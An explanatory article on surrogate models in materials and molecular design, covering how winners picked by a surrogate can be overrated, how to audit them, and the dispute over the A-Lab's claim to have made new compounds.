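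A chemist can't check this condition from the records, because the path depends on the fitted surrogate and may run through designs nobody has made. Qian and colleagues instead use the condition to guide training. They link recorded designs into plausible sequences of improvements and train a generative model on those sequences. Across the five Design-Bench problems, their method had the best average rank of 25 methods, but that average was 3.1, so other methods often beat it on particular problems.

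### What a near-perfect fit can hide

The usual measure of a surrogate's accuracy is R², the share of the variation in true values that its predictions account for. It equals 1 minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared deviations from the average. Ma and Zhao prove that R² can be completely misleading, and their proof needs only one bad prediction. Suppose half of 1,000 candidates are worth 1 and half are worth 0, and a surrogate is exactly right about all of them except one worthless candidate, which it rates at 1.1. R² is then 0.995, but the search picks the worthless candidate. The search can also pick the best candidate when R² is very low. If two candidates are worth 0 and 1 and the surrogate rates them at 0 and 3, the search picks the better one even though R² is −7.

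Ma and Zhao also put limits on the optimiser's curse in a screening campaign. If the surrogate's errors average zero and have a typical size σ, with no heavy tails, the expected overprediction at the winner among N candidates is at most

2σ√(ln N)

For 1,000 candidates this limit is 5.3σ. When the candidates are equally good and their errors are independent and normal, the overprediction is 3.24σ and grows at the same rate as the limit. Screening a million candidates instead of a thousand multiplies the limit by only 1.41. But the formula assumes that errors average zero, and a surrogate that systematically overpredicts for unfamiliar compounds can exceed the limit by a wide margin.

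### Auditing the winners

A laboratory could test a surrogate by measuring randomly chosen candidates and counting how many the surrogate badly overrates. Suppose 1% are badly overrated. If a search screens 100 candidates and picks the one with the highest prediction, its pick may be badly overrated up to 63% of the time, because overrated candidates tend to rank highest. To be 95% sure from random checks that this happens in at most 1% of searches, the laboratory would need to measure about 30,000 candidates without finding a badly overrated one.

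Ma and Zhao propose auditing the search itself. In each round, the laboratory draws a fresh pool of 100 candidates, uses the surrogate to pick one, and measures only that one. About 300 rounds without a failure give the same assurance. The result applies to one fitted surrogate and one source of candidates, so the laboratory has to repeat the audit after retraining the surrogate or changing how it generates candidates.

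This audit shows that winners are about as good as predicted, but the surrogate may still have ranked a much better candidate lower. Ruling that out takes far more measurements. A laboratory needs about 6,000 to show that the winner among 100 candidates is close to the best in at least 90% of searches. Few chemistry laboratories could make that many, and Ma and Zhao prove that no other audit can substantially reduce the number in the worst case.

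Their tests used problems for which they already knew every answer. They tuned two kinds of machine-learning model, with 1,152 and 576 possible settings, and chose among 15,625 designs for an image-recognition network. None of the tasks involved a material or a molecule. They fitted 432 surrogates and compared each one's diagnostics with how much value was lost by choosing with it. The audit measure was how often a random new candidate clearly beat the winner of a separate pool.

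With very large audits, the rank correlation between this measure and the value lost was between 0.89 and 0.99. Ma and Zhao acknowledge that an audit of that size comes close to measuring the search's performance directly. With a more practical 120 rounds, the correlation was still between 0.80 and 0.94. For R², the correlation was between 0.59 and 0.80 on the two tuning tasks, but only 0.33 to 0.38 on network design.

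Two surrogates from the tuning tests show why random checks fail. Both were linear models with the same settings, and in random checks they badly overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of candidates. Searches over 1,000 candidates never selected an overrated winner with the first surrogate and always did with the second. The outcome depended on whether the overrated candidates were at the top of the surrogate's ranking.

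### When a surrogate saves experiments

In the network-design task, Ma and Zhao looked for designs in the top 1%. Random testing needs 100 measurements on average to find one. They needed about four when they used an audited surrogate to screen 100 candidates at a time and measured only the one it ranked highest.

That figure leaves out the 200 measurements used to train the surrogate and the 120 used to audit it. With these included, the saving is 14-fold for a campaign that needs 100 good designs and sixfold for one that needs 25. A laboratory that wants a single good design would need about 324 measurements, more than three times as many as with random testing. Random testing is also a weak baseline, because a method that uses each result to choose the next experiment would do better.

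The paper's most widely applicable rule is that a surrogate may suggest any candidate, but only measurements may determine which candidate is best. Some automated systems break this rule by adding the surrogate's predictions to the data as if they were measurements. Ma and Zhao construct a case in which such a system certifies the wrong candidate every time, without running any experiment, because it counts the surrogate's predictions as evidence that those predictions are right. In one of their tests, an unchecked surrogate trained on poor designs predicted a value of 0.43 for the selected design, whose true value was 0.34.

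Auditing the winners also shows where to correct a surrogate. In simulations, Ma and Zhao replaced wrong predictions with true values, starting with the highest predictions, and the surrogate passed its audit again after 50 to 530 corrections. When they corrected predictions at random instead, 6,400 corrections did not repair any of the cases.

### Certifying a single candidate

In *Conformal Candidate Certification for Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Choi (2026) attaches a guarantee to each candidate design. The method sets aside some past experiments and measures how far the surrogate overestimated their results. It calculates a safety margin from those errors, subtracts it from the candidate's predicted value, and accepts the candidate only if the result still meets the target. For example, if the target is 1.45, a candidate with a predicted value of 1.8 and a margin of 0.3 passes because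 the result is 1.5.

A search proposes candidates with unusually high predictions, so ordinary past experiments are a poor guide to them. Choi therefore gives more weight to past experiments with high predictions, in proportion to exp(prediction/T), where T describes how strongly the search favours high predictions. In a simulated test, the margins were supposed to hold for 90% of candidates. They held for only 41.6% without the weights and for 99.0% with them. With the weights, the method accepted 16.7% of the candidates. The surrogate alone would have accepted all of them, although only 41% met the target.

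The simulation had a single input, and Choi supplied the correct value of T. Estimating T from the data made most of the margins too wide to be useful. The mathematical guarantee requires exact weights, and it covers one candidate drawn at random from the search's proposals, not the group of candidates that pass. It also covers only designs that could have appeared in the past data.

### The A-Lab dispute

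The A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Berkeley, tried to make predicted compounds instead of relying on a surrogate's predictions, but it still used a model to judge the results. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The targets came from databases of compounds that calculations predict to be stable. Robots mixed and heated the powders, then measured how the products scattered X-rays. Each crystal produces its own pattern of peaks, and software compared the measured pattern with the predicted one to decide whether the target had formed.

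In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the published patterns and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found at least one error in the analysis of 35 of the 36 products they counted as full successes. For 18, the predicted pattern fitted the data too badly to prove anything. For eight, the fit used a different structure from the one predicted. Three compounds were already in the standard database of known crystals.

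The most common error, affecting 24 products, was overlooking disorder. The predicted crystals gave each element its own positions, but in many real crystals two elements share the same positions at random. Leeman and colleagues judged that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds. One target, Mg₃NiO₄, was predicted to have magnesium and nickel in separate positions, but the measured pattern lacked a peak that this arrangement would produce. Its atomic spacing was about a quarter of the way from magnesium oxide's to nickel oxide's, as expected for a disordered mixture of the two in which a quarter of the metal atoms are nickel. Five other products were probably variants of Naples yellow, a pigment already known in ancient Egypt.

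In a first reply, reported in VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, the group's leader Gerbrand Ceder defended the results but conceded that a person could analyse the X-ray patterns better. An *Author Correction* published in *Nature* in 2026 explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science, and the paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead. The group removed one compound from its list of successes because it had been in the training data. They had also re-analysed the patterns for the other 40 by hand, confirming 36 and finding four inconclusive, and reviewers checked this re-analysis.

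The corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, whereas Leeman and colleagues count the same product as a known material. The team that ran the laboratory no longer claims to have found dozens of new materials. Its claim that the robots usually made the intended material is better supported, although many samples contained large amounts of other substances.

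The mistake about novelty began with an assumption in the calculations. Standard software can't represent a fraction of an atom, so the databases list every compound as perfectly ordered. The A-Lab then chose targets that were missing from the database of known crystals, which omits many disordered compounds. A search for missing entries tends to pick up ordered versions of familiar materials, since they look new and are calculated to be stable.

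MatterGen, a generative model from Microsoft, proposed the compound TaCr₂O₆, which formed in the laboratory with tantalum and chromium sharing positions in the crystal. Juelsholt argues in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* that the compound was already known and was in MatterGen's training data.

### Rules from chemistry

Chemists can also exclude impossible candidates with rules that don't depend on the surrogate. In a molecule, valence rules limit how many bonds each atom forms, usually four for carbon and one for hydrogen. In a salt or an oxide, the charges have to balance. Magnesium and nickel normally carry a charge of +2 and oxygen −2, so Mg₃NiO₄ passes with +8 and −8, while Mg₃NiO₅ fails with +8 and −10. Like the physical equations in a weather model, these rules apply far beyond the data used to fit the model. But a compound can satisfy them and still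 be useless, and they give the same result for an ordered crystal and a disordered one with the same formula.

Such rules exclude real materials if they are applied too strictly. A valence rule that always gives carbon four bonds excludes carbon monoxide. The layered oxide K₀.₃MnO₂, which Leeman and colleagues mention as a known compound, is electrically neutral only if its manganese has an average charge of +3.7. Some of its manganese atoms carry +3 and others +4, so a program that gives every manganese atom the same whole-number charge would reject it.

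Synthesisability, meaning whether a laboratory can make the compound, is harder to turn into a rule, so researchers often use calculated stability instead. A compound counts as stable if no mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition has lower energy. The A-Lab's targets had to be stable or within 0.01 electronvolts per atom of stability, and predicted not to react with air.

The A-Lab's results partly measure how well this filter works. By the corrected count, the laboratory made 36 of 57 targets (63%), and it found no clear relation between calculated stability and success. Every target had already passed the filter, so the filter could still be useful despite this result. Measuring its effect would require trying to make some of the compounds it rejects.

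The A-Lab's limit would exclude LaMnO₃, which chemists make routinely. The calculation overstates its energy, putting it 0.12 electronvolts above the stable level, twelve times the limit. The same error made a competing compound, La₅Mn₅O₁₆, look stable enough to be a target, though it probably isn't stable. Every attempt to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ produced LaMnO₃ instead.

Of the 17 targets the A-Lab failed to make, 11 involved reactions that were too slow under its standard procedure, a problem unrelated to the compounds' stability. When researchers later reground two of these samples by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, both compounds formed. A synthesisability model trained on the robots' record would have learned to classify both as impossible to make.
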